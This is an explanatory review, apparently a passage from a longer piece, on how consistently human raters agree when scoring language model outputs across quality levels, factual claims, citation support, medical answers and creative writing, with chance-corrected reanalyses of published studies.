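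With three raters per output, researchers can sort the outputs by each rater's scores in turn and average the results. But one person's score is a noisy guide to quality, so some outputs in the middle group will really be good or bad, and a true peak in disagreement will look flatter than it is. Sorting by the average score of several separate raters reduces this problem.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also used a separate rater. It classed texts as clear if two people gave them the same label and ambiguous if they did not, then compared language models' labels with a third person's. In the studies where people agreed less overall, agreement between models and the third person was about 0.81 on clear texts and 0.65 on ambiguous ones. Because the third person's label did not affect the sorting, this gap shows that some texts were harder to label. But the labels were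 categories, not quality scores, so the results don't show whether medium quality is harder to judge.

This problem affects the media tests less than a study with two raters, because many of the tests had more than 20 votes per file and chance has less effect on an average of 20 scores. More raters do not remove the problem entirely, since the average is still 3 if a hundred people split evenly between 1 and 5.

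### Korean answers: agreement was highest on the worst

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked directly at how rater agreement on language model outputs varies by score. For their KUDGE dataset, they wrote 90 prompts about Korean topics, such as food, history and politics, and collected answers from 31 models. Fifteen native speakers scored the answers from 1 to 5, with two raters for each answer. The raters had half an hour of training, a scoring guide and an example answer worth a 5, and they had to justify their scores.

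Even with this help, the two raters gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. They differed by one point on 30.7% of answers and by two or more on 17.1%.

Son and colleagues then checked how often, when one rater gave an answer a particular score, the other rater gave it the same score. The match rate was highest for 1s and fell with each higher score, down to its lowest for 5s. They conclude that raters commonly agree on which answers are poor but often disagree on which are excellent.

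The match rate was lowest for scores of 5, not for scores in the middle of the scale. The high agreement on 1s is easy to explain, because raters can err in only one direction at the end of the scale, but the same is true of 5s.

### Common scores are easier to match

One possible explanation is that 5s were rarer than 1s. Two raters who each give many 1s and few 5s will match on 1s by chance more often than on 5s. Sorting by one rater's score avoids the problem with averages, but with only two raters, the match rate for each score still depends on how common that score is.

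To see how large this effect could be, suppose that both raters recognise the correct score on 38% of answers, whatever that score is. On the rest, each picks a score at random, but picks low scores more often:

| Score | Share of all scores | How often the other rater matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | 54% |
| 3 | 20% | 51% |
| 4 | 15% | 48% |
| 5 | 10% | 44% |

Overall agreement among these imaginary raters is 52.2%, as in KUDGE. Their match rate falls steadily from a score of 1 to a score of 5, even though they are exactly as good at recognising excellent answers as terrible ones.

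The shares in this example are invented. The published comparison converts the counts for each score into percentages, so we can't tell how common each score was or how much of the real fall comes from frequency. There are signs that low scores were common, though. The 31 models included small ones and several built mainly for English. Son and colleagues examined 15% of the dataset, or about 376 answers, and found 149 with non-Korean characters or sentences and 105 that people considered incomplete, for instance because the model refused to answer.

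Anyone with the original scores could check this by applying kappa's formula to each score's match rate, using that score's share as the chance agreement. In the invented example, this gives 0.38 for every score, and the apparent difference between good and bad answers disappears. If the real KUDGE scores still showed a fall after this correction, frequency could not fully explain it.

A genuine difference is plausible because one obvious fault shows that an answer is bad, whereas raters must check for hidden faults to be sure that an answer is excellent. People often miss such faults. In another experiment by Son and colleagues, an annotator inserted false information into 88 answers that had originally scored above 4, and three reviewers checked whether the altered passages were true. All three recognised the error in only 54 of the 88 answers. Raters with different knowledge could therefore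 agree about an answer in the wrong language but disagree about a fluent answer with a wrong date.

The published KUDGE dataset leaves out answers on which the two scores differed by two points or more. All of these answers have average scores between 2 and 4, so the medium answers that remain are the ones on which raters nearly agreed. Measuring disagreement in the published data would therefore underestimate it for medium answers. The published data is probably also an easier test for LLM judges than the full set of answers would be.

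### Legal summaries: agreement near the top

Raters can agree about very good outputs as well as bad ones. In *From Judgments to Issues*, two raters scored a language model's account of 28 legal issues on several dimensions, and most scores were near the top of a five-point scale. The raters gave exactly the same score 64.3% to 100% of the time, depending on the dimension, although 28 issues is a small sample.

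Chance matters here too, but for the opposite reason from KUDGE, because high scores were so common. On the quality of the legal language, the two raters averaged 4.89 and 4.79 and gave the same score 89.3% of the time. If they used only 4s and 5s, they would have matched about 72% of the time by chance. They did better than that, but much of their agreement can be explained by the fact that both gave nearly everything high scores.

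The raters agreed least about whether the model had stated the issue in sufficiently general terms. They disagreed on ten of the 28 issues, and their averages were 4.75 and 4.32, so the same rater must have given the lower score in at least eight of the ten cases. That rater was probably just stricter. Two people can rank every output in the same order and still give different scores because they disagree about what deserves a 5. Pairwise comparison or subtracting each rater's own average would remove this kind of disagreement.

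Differences in strictness could also help make disagreement peak at medium quality. A strict rater and a lenient rater may both give a terrible answer a 1, because the strict rater has no lower score to use. On a medium answer, both can go higher or lower, so their scores reflect the difference in strictness.

### Dialogue replies: agreement at both extremes

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found that raters agreed more at both ends of the quality scale than in the middle. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations by professional writers on subjects such as customer service, tutoring and cooking. At each turn, a language model saw the conversation so far and wrote the next message. Five raters then compared the model's message with the writer's.

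The raters scored how similar the two messages were in content, from 1 to 5, and in style, as 1, 3 or 5. They also decided whether the model's message was a reasonable way to continue, yes or no. Subasic and colleagues also included random messages taken from elsewhere as tests, such as a remark about flower arranging in reply to a person making an Italian pizza. Other test messages were paraphrases of the human writer's own message.

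Average kappa across the dataset was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about 25% of items. Agreement was highest on the random messages, which got the lowest scores, and on the paraphrases, which got the highest. Agreement was similar across the actual language models, whose scores fell in between.

This supports the idea that raters disagree most about medium quality, and the sorting problem can't explain it. Subasic and colleagues knew which messages were random and which were paraphrases before anyone scored them, so split votes could not move a message from one group to another.

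But most of the scores measure similarity to a human reply, not quality. A paraphrase of a dull human message should score higher than an excellent message that makes a different point. In one example, a student asks how much money Janet has after starting with $5, spending $3 and getting $1.50 back. The human writer's message gives the answer, $3.50, and offers to explain. The model's message gives the same answer and shows every step of the calculation, and one rater gave it a 2 for content. The instructions allowed up to a 3 for a longer message that included all the information in the writer's, so another careful rater could easily have given a different score.

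The middle score also had two unrelated meanings. Raters were told to give a 3 for content when the messages partly overlapped, but also when the model's message was unreadable or incoherent. Disagreement around 3 in this dataset may therefore come partly from the instructions.

The yes/no question about reasonableness is closer to a judgment of quality, but it has no middle answer and every source except the random messages scored above 80% on it, so it can't show how much raters disagree about medium quality. Subasic and colleagues had tried asking which of two messages was more reasonable, and found that raters struggled to choose consistently when both made sense, as the quality gap model predicts.

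A model that Subasic and colleagues trained on the writers' conversations scored roughly 40% higher for content and style than ordinary models such as GPT-4o, yet raters agreed about as often on its messages as on theirs. Agreement differed only for messages chosen to be extreme. As in the media tests, agreement may stay about the same across a wide middle range of quality, although a model's average can hide large differences between its individual messages.

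### LLM judges on unanimous and divided items

Subasic and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge did better on items where people agreed. They took the score that most raters had given each item and checked how often the judge matched it:

| Raters who gave the winning score | People | LLM judge, 1–5 scale | LLM judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four of five | 69% | 38% | 80% |
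| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The column for people appears to give the average share of raters who chose the winning score. The two judge columns cannot be compared with each other, because matching one of two answers is easier than matching one of five. Asking the judge to explain its answers changed the results by at most seven percentage points.

The judge's results rise with human agreement in both columns, partly because disagreement among people limits how well any judge can match them. The unanimous items also probably include many of the random messages and paraphrases, which are easy for both people and machines to score. Even ROUGE-L, a simple measure of shared wording, correlated at 0.68 with people's content scores on unanimous items, compared with 0.33 on all items. Part of that increase may also come from a wider spread of scores on the unanimous items.

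Still, on the 1–5 scale the judge missed 37% of the scores that all five people agreed on, so human disagreement can't explain those misses. Different instructions don't seem to be the cause either. When Subasic and colleagues gave the judge the same instructions as the raters, its correlation with the raters' content scores was 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 it reached with a prompt written for it.

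## Factual questions and other answers that can be checked

Raters' preferences should matter less when a question has a correct answer they can look up. For example, two raters with different tastes in writing can still agree that Canberra is the capital of Australia. By the agreement formula for pairwise comparisons, two raters who independently judge 95% of true-or-false claims correctly agree on 90.5% of them, while two who can only guess agree on half.

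When a question has a correct answer, raters agree more only if they can find that answer. They need a source, enough knowledge to understand it, and time to check the claims. They also need instructions to judge correctness, because a rater asked which of two answers is better overall may knowingly prefer the one with more mistakes if it is clearer or more complete.

### One false claim in ten

Suppose a model describes a museum in ten claims about its history, collection and opening hours. Nine are true, and the tenth, that the museum opens on Mondays, is false. Two raters check the claims and agree on which one is false. One still gives the answer a 4 out of 5 because it is 90% correct, while the other gives it a 2 because a visitor who trusted it could waste a trip.

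Raters who agree on every fact could still choose different answers in a pairwise comparison. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, and another makes five, all true. The second has a higher share of true claims (100% against 90%), but the first has more true claims in total.

Two raters can also give an answer the same score when they disagree about which of its claims are wrong. If one thinks only the opening day is wrong and the other thinks only the founding date is wrong, both may give the answer a 4.

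Overall scores may also give little weight to factual errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected ratings of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the predicted quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The second group may have cared about factual errors but missed them, since nobody had told them to look.

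### Agreement on single claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured rater agreement on individual claims. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the web-searching PerplexityAI write biographies of 183 people. One group of people split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each. A second group compared the statements with English Wikipedia and labelled them supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two raters labelled the same statements for a tenth of the data.

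| System | Claims per biography | Raters gave the same label | Approximate kappa | Raters agree on every claim in a biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26 | 96% | 0.93 | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 35 | 90% | 0.82 | 3% |
| PerplexityAI | 41 | 88% | 0.73 | 0.5% |

The first two columns of figures come from Min and colleagues. The kappas are estimates based on the label shares in the full dataset, and the last column assumes that disagreements are independent. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult biographies, so complete agreement should be more common than the table shows.

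Two raters can disagree about individual claims and still reach similar overall results. At 88% agreement, they would differ on about five of PerplexityAI's 41 claims. If neither rater was stricter than the other, these differences would partly cancel out, and the raters' counts of supported claims would typically differ by about two.

Min and colleagues chose biographies, which are well suited to checking because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements. Raters only had to decide whether Wikipedia supported each statement. They did not have to judge how serious an error was, because every claim counted equally. Even so, a review of 30 statements by PerplexityAI that raters had marked as unsupported found five that were subjective and three that raters had labelled wrongly. Another seven required reading a whole Wikipedia page, often to confirm that it did not mention something.

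Agreement was lower in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), which used the same three labels and freelancers with experience in fact-checking. Two raters gave the same label to 74.4% of claims by Llama-13b-chat, 85.3% by Tulu-v2-13b-dpo and 84.2% by ChatGPT. Raters took three to five minutes for a paragraph containing about 21 claims, or 9 to 14 seconds per claim, which leaves little time to look anything up. Haste may explain the lower agreement, but the agreement figures come from only the ten paragraphs per model that had two raters.

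### Agreement on whole answers

Experts agree much less when they judge long answers as a whole. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts (four with a PhD and one with a master's degree) to rank research reports on computer science questions. The experts saw three reports at a time, drawn from six systems, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. They spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three. In the 600 pairwise comparisons derived from these rankings, two experts gave the same verdict only 55% of the time.

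FActScore also gave raters three options, so random choices would produce 33% agreement in both studies. But the studies used different raters, texts and instructions, so the gap between 55% and roughly 90% cannot be attributed only to asking about whole answers.

In some of the disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if these cases receive half credit, but this cannot be right as described, because giving half credit to all of the remaining 45% of comparisons would only raise agreement to 77.5%. If these cases actually received full credit, they made up about 28% of comparisons, and the experts preferred opposite reports in 17%.

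The same pattern appears in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), where medical annotators agreed little when comparing two answers. Most of their disagreements were about whether either answer was better, rather than which one.

The experts who ranked research reports also differed in how much weight they gave each quality. In a further test, Hwang and colleagues had them judge relevance, coverage and citations separately before ranking the reports overall. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims.

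Experts can disagree about answers even in subjects with many established facts. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts compared pairs of long answers in their own fields. Agreement was fair in economics, moderate in biology and physics, and substantial in history. The higher agreement in history than in physics suggests that agreement does not depend mainly on whether a field has settled answers. The paper attributes disagreement to the many properties of a long answer and to experts' subjective judgments about how much each should count. Experts agreed more when comparing a highly upvoted human answer with a less popular one than when comparing a human answer with one from GPT-3, possibly because the two human answers differed more in quality.

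Researchers can design the task to make agreement easier. In *LFQA-E* (2024), raters extracted the key information from a reference answer, then checked which of two answers contained it. The instructions focused on factuality and completeness. Raters could start only after reaching 90% consistency on 35 practice items, so any later agreement would partly reflect training and selection.

Another approach is to ask raters where an answer is wrong. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) argues that an overall preference does not reveal specific errors, so its experts marked the faulty words or sentences in answers to 698 questions.

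Agreement also depends on raters checking the same claims. Hwang and colleagues first let experts choose five to eight central claims per report and check whether the citations supported them, while an LLM judge chose its own claims. The judge agreed with the experts on 50% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the measure and on how well the experts knew the topic. In a follow-up where both assessed the same claims, agreement was 69% on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% on whether individual citations were relevant. The two tests measured agreement differently, so using the same claims may not explain the whole increase.

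### Does the cited document support the sentence?

Checking a citation should be one of the easier factual tasks, because the rater has both the claim and the evidence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied this task in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes an answer using documents found by a search system.

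The study covered 45 submissions answering 36 questions from real web searches. Assessors trained by the US standards agency NIST read each sentence with the first passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and judged whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the same pairs. For 22 questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own on 4,165 pairs.

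The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of pairs when the assessors worked from scratch, and to 72% when they saw the machine's label. Correcting for chance gives kappas of about 0.33 and 0.57. The next table uses the published counts to show how often a label from either side matched the other:

| Label | Expected by chance, from scratch | Match from scratch | Match with GPT-4o's label shown |
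|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 43% | 70% | 81% |
| Partial support | 29% | 39% | 65% |
| No support | 24% | 52% | 64% |

When raters judged from scratch, their agreement on partial support was only ten percentage points above chance. Min and colleagues had avoided a partial-support label in FActScore because its definition may be subjective. A sentence with two supported facts and one unsupported fact clearly has partial support, but raters may disagree about a sentence that slightly overstates its source. Splitting sentences into single claims separates supported facts from unsupported ones, but a single claim can still overstate its source.

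#### How far the human assessors agreed

The 56% and 72% figures compare human assessors with GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 pairs that the assessor and GPT-4o had labeled differently, and had another person judge them from scratch. In the first condition, this independent judge agreed with the original assessor on 31% of the sampled pairs and with GPT-4o on 51%. In the second condition, the judge agreed with the assessor on 37% and with GPT-4o on 52%.

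The agreement rate of about one third between human assessors covers only pairs on which the first assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. The omitted pairs were probably easier. If the independent judge had matched the first assessor on all of them, the two people would have agreed on about 70% of all pairs in the first condition (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.31). Their true agreement could be lower, because nobody measured it on the omitted pairs.

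Thakur and colleagues take the result as evidence that an LLM judge can be a reliable alternative to a human assessor. It suggests that many disagreements were not GPT-4o's mistakes. But there was only one independent judge, who may have been more lenient than the original assessors. In the sample, the original assessors chose "no support" for 47% of pairs, while the independent judge chose "full support" for 50%.

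Some assessors misread the evidence. One chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 during their romance, although the cited passage gave both ages as 19. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors overlooked facts in the middle or at the end of passages, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew.

#### What seeing the machine's label did

The rise from 56% to 72% may be partly due to the two conditions using different questions. Seeing GPT-4o's label may also have helped the assessors notice evidence they would have missed, or they may have accepted the label without checking it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls such uncritical acceptance the "rubber-stamp effect".

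Thakur and colleagues suggest that assessors who saw GPT-4o's label tended to overrule it only when it was obviously wrong. If so, an independent judge should usually have sided with the assessors on the remaining disagreements, but this judge sided with GPT-4o more often. The published results don't show how much of the extra agreement reflects better judgment.

People who know less about a topic may defer more to an LLM judge. When experts and an LLM judge differed on whether passages were relevant, Hwang and colleagues showed the experts the judge's explanation. The experts insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, and otherwise switched or accepted the judge's verdict as another reasonable view. Experts answering questions near their own field switched more often than experts who had written the questions about topics they knew intimately.

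To measure how far people agree, a project needs at least some ratings from people who have not seen a machine's label. Two assessors who copy the same label will agree with each other whether or not the label is right.

### Doctors and other professionals

In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, each physician reads a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then decides whether the response meets the criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of response and criterion. Most combinations had two physicians, and at least one physician disagreed with the others on 22.5% of the combinations.

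Corrected for chance, the 77.5% agreement falls to a score of only about 0.36. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55% to 75% from HealthBench's own report. That range may be lower because HealthBench evaluates graders with macro F1, a measure that gives the rarer "not met" label as much weight as the common one.

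Little of the disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their decisions, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some conversations as lacking context or containing ambiguous wording. The odds of a disagreement were 2.55 times as high for these as for conversations without any uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the uncertainty was about medicine itself. This may be because physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the right diagnosis. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

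Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. But they estimated quality from the same decisions they used to measure disagreement, which creates the same bias as sorting outputs by their average score. When they left the decision in question out of the quality estimate, the relationship between quality and disagreement became much weaker but did not disappear, and they acknowledge that some of the bias may remain.

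*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians who independently graded 23 sets of model answers to 250 cases, using up to 30 criteria per answer. It describes their agreement as "substantial but non-uniform". The answers that were difficult to grade were often plausible but left out explicit details, such as when to seek emergency care or how long to wait for a follow-up. If a criterion requires an emergency warning, one physician may accept "get help if it gets worse" and another may want specific symptoms, because they interpret the criterion differently even though both understand the answer.

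Expertise helps raters check an answer, but they still disagree on questions that divide their profession. Such disagreement also occurs when no language model is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding. They also cite a kappa of 0.28 for diagnoses of major depression in trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5.

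*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals from the relevant occupation ranked documents, spreadsheets and other work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. On the 220 tasks in the public set, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

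These experts had the knowledge and time to check the work, but the instructions did not tell them to judge only correctness. Their judgments also reflected structure, style, formatting and relevance. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance, so two graders could have agreed on each model's strengths and still preferred different models.

### Raters who agree can both be wrong

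Suppose two raters judge ten claims about a museum, one of which is false. If both accept all ten, they agree completely but have both missed the error. If one of them then checks the opening hours and finds that they are wrong, that rater is now right about all ten claims, but the two raters' agreement falls to 90%.

Two raters who each independently miss 10% of false claims agree on 82% of all false claims, and so do two raters who each miss 90%. If training reduces the share they miss from 90% to 50%, agreement falls from 82% to 50%, even though each rater catches five times as many false claims. Agreement alone therefore cannot show whether raters are good at detecting false claims.

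Majority voting does not help if most raters make the same mistake. If each of eleven raters independently has a 70% chance of believing a confident but false statement, a majority will believe it 92% of the time.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording has this effect. They instructed five language models to write in a cautious and uncertain way, or in an authoritative and persuasive way, and also collected answers without either instruction. Crowd workers, who did not see the instructions, marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a smaller sample carefully themselves. The results leave out answers in which the model refused the request:

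| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors as the writing became more confident, while the researchers found more. The crowd reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. A developer who relied on the crowd would have concluded that authoritative answers were the most accurate.

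The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the higher rate of actual errors in authoritative answers could be due to chance. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were checking their own hypothesis, though they call their ratings an estimate, not an unbiased standard. Still, it is hard to explain why the crowd reported so few errors in authoritative answers unless they missed many.

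Lack of time probably contributed. Crowd workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they also had to read the request and both answers and look for several other kinds of error.

Raters' general impressions also influenced their factual ratings. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. Raters should have marked it as irrelevant without lowering its factual rating, but they also marked it down for factual errors. They may have first decided that the answer was bad and then found reasons.

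Combining votes may have hidden some errors that individual raters noticed. In the earlier test with ten types of error, agreement was lowest for factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64. Under the usual formula, a value that low is possible only if individual raters reported factual errors in at least 14% of answers. After Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict for each answer, the rate was only 4% to 8%, depending on the source of the answers. Some of the outvoted reports were probably false alarms, but others may have been correct. For factual errors, looking up a claim that one rater has questioned may be better than letting the others outvote that rater.

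Errors that raters share can also affect training. Crowd workers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour confident wording whether or not the claims are true. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, and suggest that its training on human preferences may be the reason. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways. All the models date from 2023, so these error rates do not describe current models.

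## Creative writing and other matters of taste

Raters' agreement about stories ranges from barely better than chance to higher than in several of the studies of factual answers, even though no source can settle whether a story is moving or original. Much of this variation seems to depend on which stories the raters read and what they had to judge.

### Fourteen questions about short stories

*Art or Artifice?* (2023) introduced the Torrance Test for Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes/no questions based on suggestions from eight writers and teachers of writing. Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and writers with a master's degree in creative writing, applied the questions to 48 stories. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. For each of these, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from a one-sentence plot summary. Three experts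 judged each group of four stories without knowing who had written them.

Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. The table shows the two questions with the highest agreement and the two with the lowest:

| Question, shortened | Yes, *New Yorker* | Yes, Claude 1.3 | Yes, GPT-4 | Yes, GPT-3.5 | Kappa | Kappa from source alone |
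|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the story have both a surface meaning and a subtext? | 89% | 6% | 11% | 3% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Would an average reader get a unique and original idea from it? | 75% | 11% | 19% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Do its elements form a unified, engaging and satisfying whole? | 92% | 56% | 33% | 22% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Does it show insight into the balance between scene and summary? | 92% | 58% | 50% | 8% | 0.27 | 0.35 |

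Experts agreed more about subtext than about whether a story holds together. The low agreement on the third question may be partly due to its wording, since a story can be unified without being engaging. But the question about original ideas is hardly more precise, and it had one of the highest kappas.

The last column, which is not from the study, offers a better explanation. It gives the kappa we would expect if experts answered at random, saying yes at the rate observed for each source. For subtext, this is 0.65, almost the same as the real figure. Nearly all the *New Yorker* stories passed and nearly all the models' stories failed, so experts could agree often without agreeing about which of GPT-4's stories had more subtext. Experts gave mixed answers on whether the models' stories held together, which left more room for disagreement.

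Across all 14 questions, the source of a story alone would produce an average kappa of about 0.40, and the actual average was 0.41. Experts therefore seem to have agreed mainly about the difference between *New Yorker* stories and the models' stories. On most questions, they agreed about stories from the same source little more than they would by chance. The main exception is the question about original ideas. The four stories in each group shared a plot, so experts may have found some plots more original regardless of who wrote the story.

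Experts agreed more about how many of the 14 questions deserved a yes, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Adding up the answers averages out some errors, and a correlation isn't affected by how strict each expert is. However, the *New Yorker* stories averaged 11.9 yes answers, while the models' stories averaged between 1.2 and 4.2. That gap alone could produce the whole correlation if experts' totals typically differed by two or three points from the average for the story's source.

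The experts also ranked each group of stories by personal preference, a direct test of taste. They put the *New Yorker* story first in 32 of 36 rankings. Three experts ranked each group, which gives 36 pairs of experts, and the four dissenting rankings could affect at most eight of those pairs. At least 78% of pairs therefore chose the same favourite, while random choices would match 25% of the time.

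Experts probably agreed much less about the other places in the ranking. Claude's story came second almost twice as often as GPT-4's. If experts preferred Claude's story two times in three, two experts might agree on how to order the two stories only 56% of the time. Differences in taste therefore did not prevent agreement when the quality gap was wide, but they may have mattered more when it was narrow.

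### Human stories against model stories

A high win rate for human writing does not necessarily mean that raters agreed. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 18 raters compare 100 pairs of narratives, mostly film plots, each pairing a human narrative with a model's. At least two raters judged which narrative in each pair was more creative, and the majority decided when they disagreed. The human narrative won in 88 pairs.

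We cannot tell from the 88 wins how often the raters agreed. If three raters judged every pair and always split two to one, the human narratives could still have won 88 times, but two raters would have agreed only a third of the time. If each rater instead had a 78% chance of choosing the human narrative in any pair, a majority of three would choose it about 88% of the time, and two raters would agree 66% of the time.

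Raters can also agree completely without always choosing the same kind of writer. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used 100 sets of three stories to test which of two stories was more similar to the third. In 11 sets, the third story was by a human, and the other two were by a human and a model. Raters chose the model's story in eight of these sets (73%), and the reported agreement was 100%.

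Overall agreement in that study was 86%. It was particularly low when the two stories to choose between came from different models and the third story came from neither. Similarity is a narrower question than quality, and people could apparently judge it consistently for stories, but their agreement still depended on how much the choices differed.

The way a study asks about quality can also make raters appear to agree. For part of its data, *StoryAlign* (2026) grouped each of 600 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories posted on Reddit, with three model stories. It assumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm this. *StoryAlign* discarded the 91 cases they marked as unsure and kept the other 509, so annotators apparently never rejected the human story outright.

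Blind ratings of stories from the same collection gave a very different result. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked 115 people to score 100 human stories and 100 stories by five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 11 qualities from 1 to 5. For overall creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The only significant differences were in elaboration and authenticity (having a genuine and personal voice), and the models' stories scored higher on both.

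The two groups of stories could have similar averages even if everyone agreed on which stories were good and which were bad, so the averages don't show that raters disagreed. The study collected 441 sets of ratings for 200 stories, about two per story, which is not much for measuring agreement about individual stories.

Translation may also have made human and model stories seem more alike. Raters could read the stories in Italian or English, and over 90% of them were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian was partly judging a model's prose.

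The choice of human stories for comparison matters at least as much as the choice of models. GPT-4's stories did far worse than the *New Yorker* stories, but in a study from the same period, they did at least as well as popular stories from Reddit. Agreement between raters in that study was also among the highest found for creative writing.

### High agreement on psychological depth

For *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), five students scored 97 short stories from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.72 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.74. That agreement is surprisingly high, because several of these qualities concern the reader's own reactions.

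Harel-Canada and colleagues chose five raters from 47 applicants in the English and psychology departments of one university, based on their interests and experience in analysing stories, so the raters were not typical readers. The students then had a tutorial and a practice session, and answered questions that checked their understanding of each quality. Their shared backgrounds and training could both have raised agreement, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

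The stories also varied widely in quality. The human ones came from three levels of popularity on Reddit, with averages of 1,434, 263 and 9 upvotes. The models ranged from the smallest Llama 2 to GPT-4. A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose that each score equals the story's quality plus a personal deviation, which includes both the rater's taste and any mistakes. Then

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of deviations)

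where reliability is roughly the agreement beyond chance between individual raters. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.96 points and the personal deviations have one of 0.6, reliability is 0.72. If the same raters scored stories with half as much spread in quality, it would be 0.39.

The gap between this study's 0.72 and the 0.41 in *Art or Artifice?* therefore does not show that the students had more similar tastes than the experts. The measures also differ, because this version of alpha counts near misses on a five-point scale as partial agreement, while the experts could only answer yes or no.

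The five alphas may be so close because the students' general impression of each story influenced all five scores. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, people's scores for overall creativity also correlated with their scores for all ten other qualities. If general impressions drive the scores, high agreement on empathy may mean only that raters agreed on which stories they liked.

### The same story, read in different ways

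Agreement can also vary widely when the raters and texts stay the same. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) used very short stories in which one event had been changed and a person or model had rewritten the ending to fit. Three raters judged 200 of these stories without knowing who had written the endings.

The raters used three-point scales for three of the criteria. A logical story had to be free of impossible events, a rational one had to connect all its parts, and a complete one had to keep the key stages of the original plot. The raters also marked stages such as a disruption and the attempt to repair it. The number of different stages determined a fourth score, narrativity, which measures how much of a narrative structure the text has.

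Liu and colleagues report the reliability of the three raters' average score, which is higher than the reliability of one rater's score because individual differences partly cancel out. If r₃ is the reported figure, the figure for a single rater is

r₁ = r₃ / (3 − 2r₃)

| Criterion | Average of three raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Narrativity | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Complete | 0.58 | 0.32 |
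| Logical | 0.36 | 0.16 |

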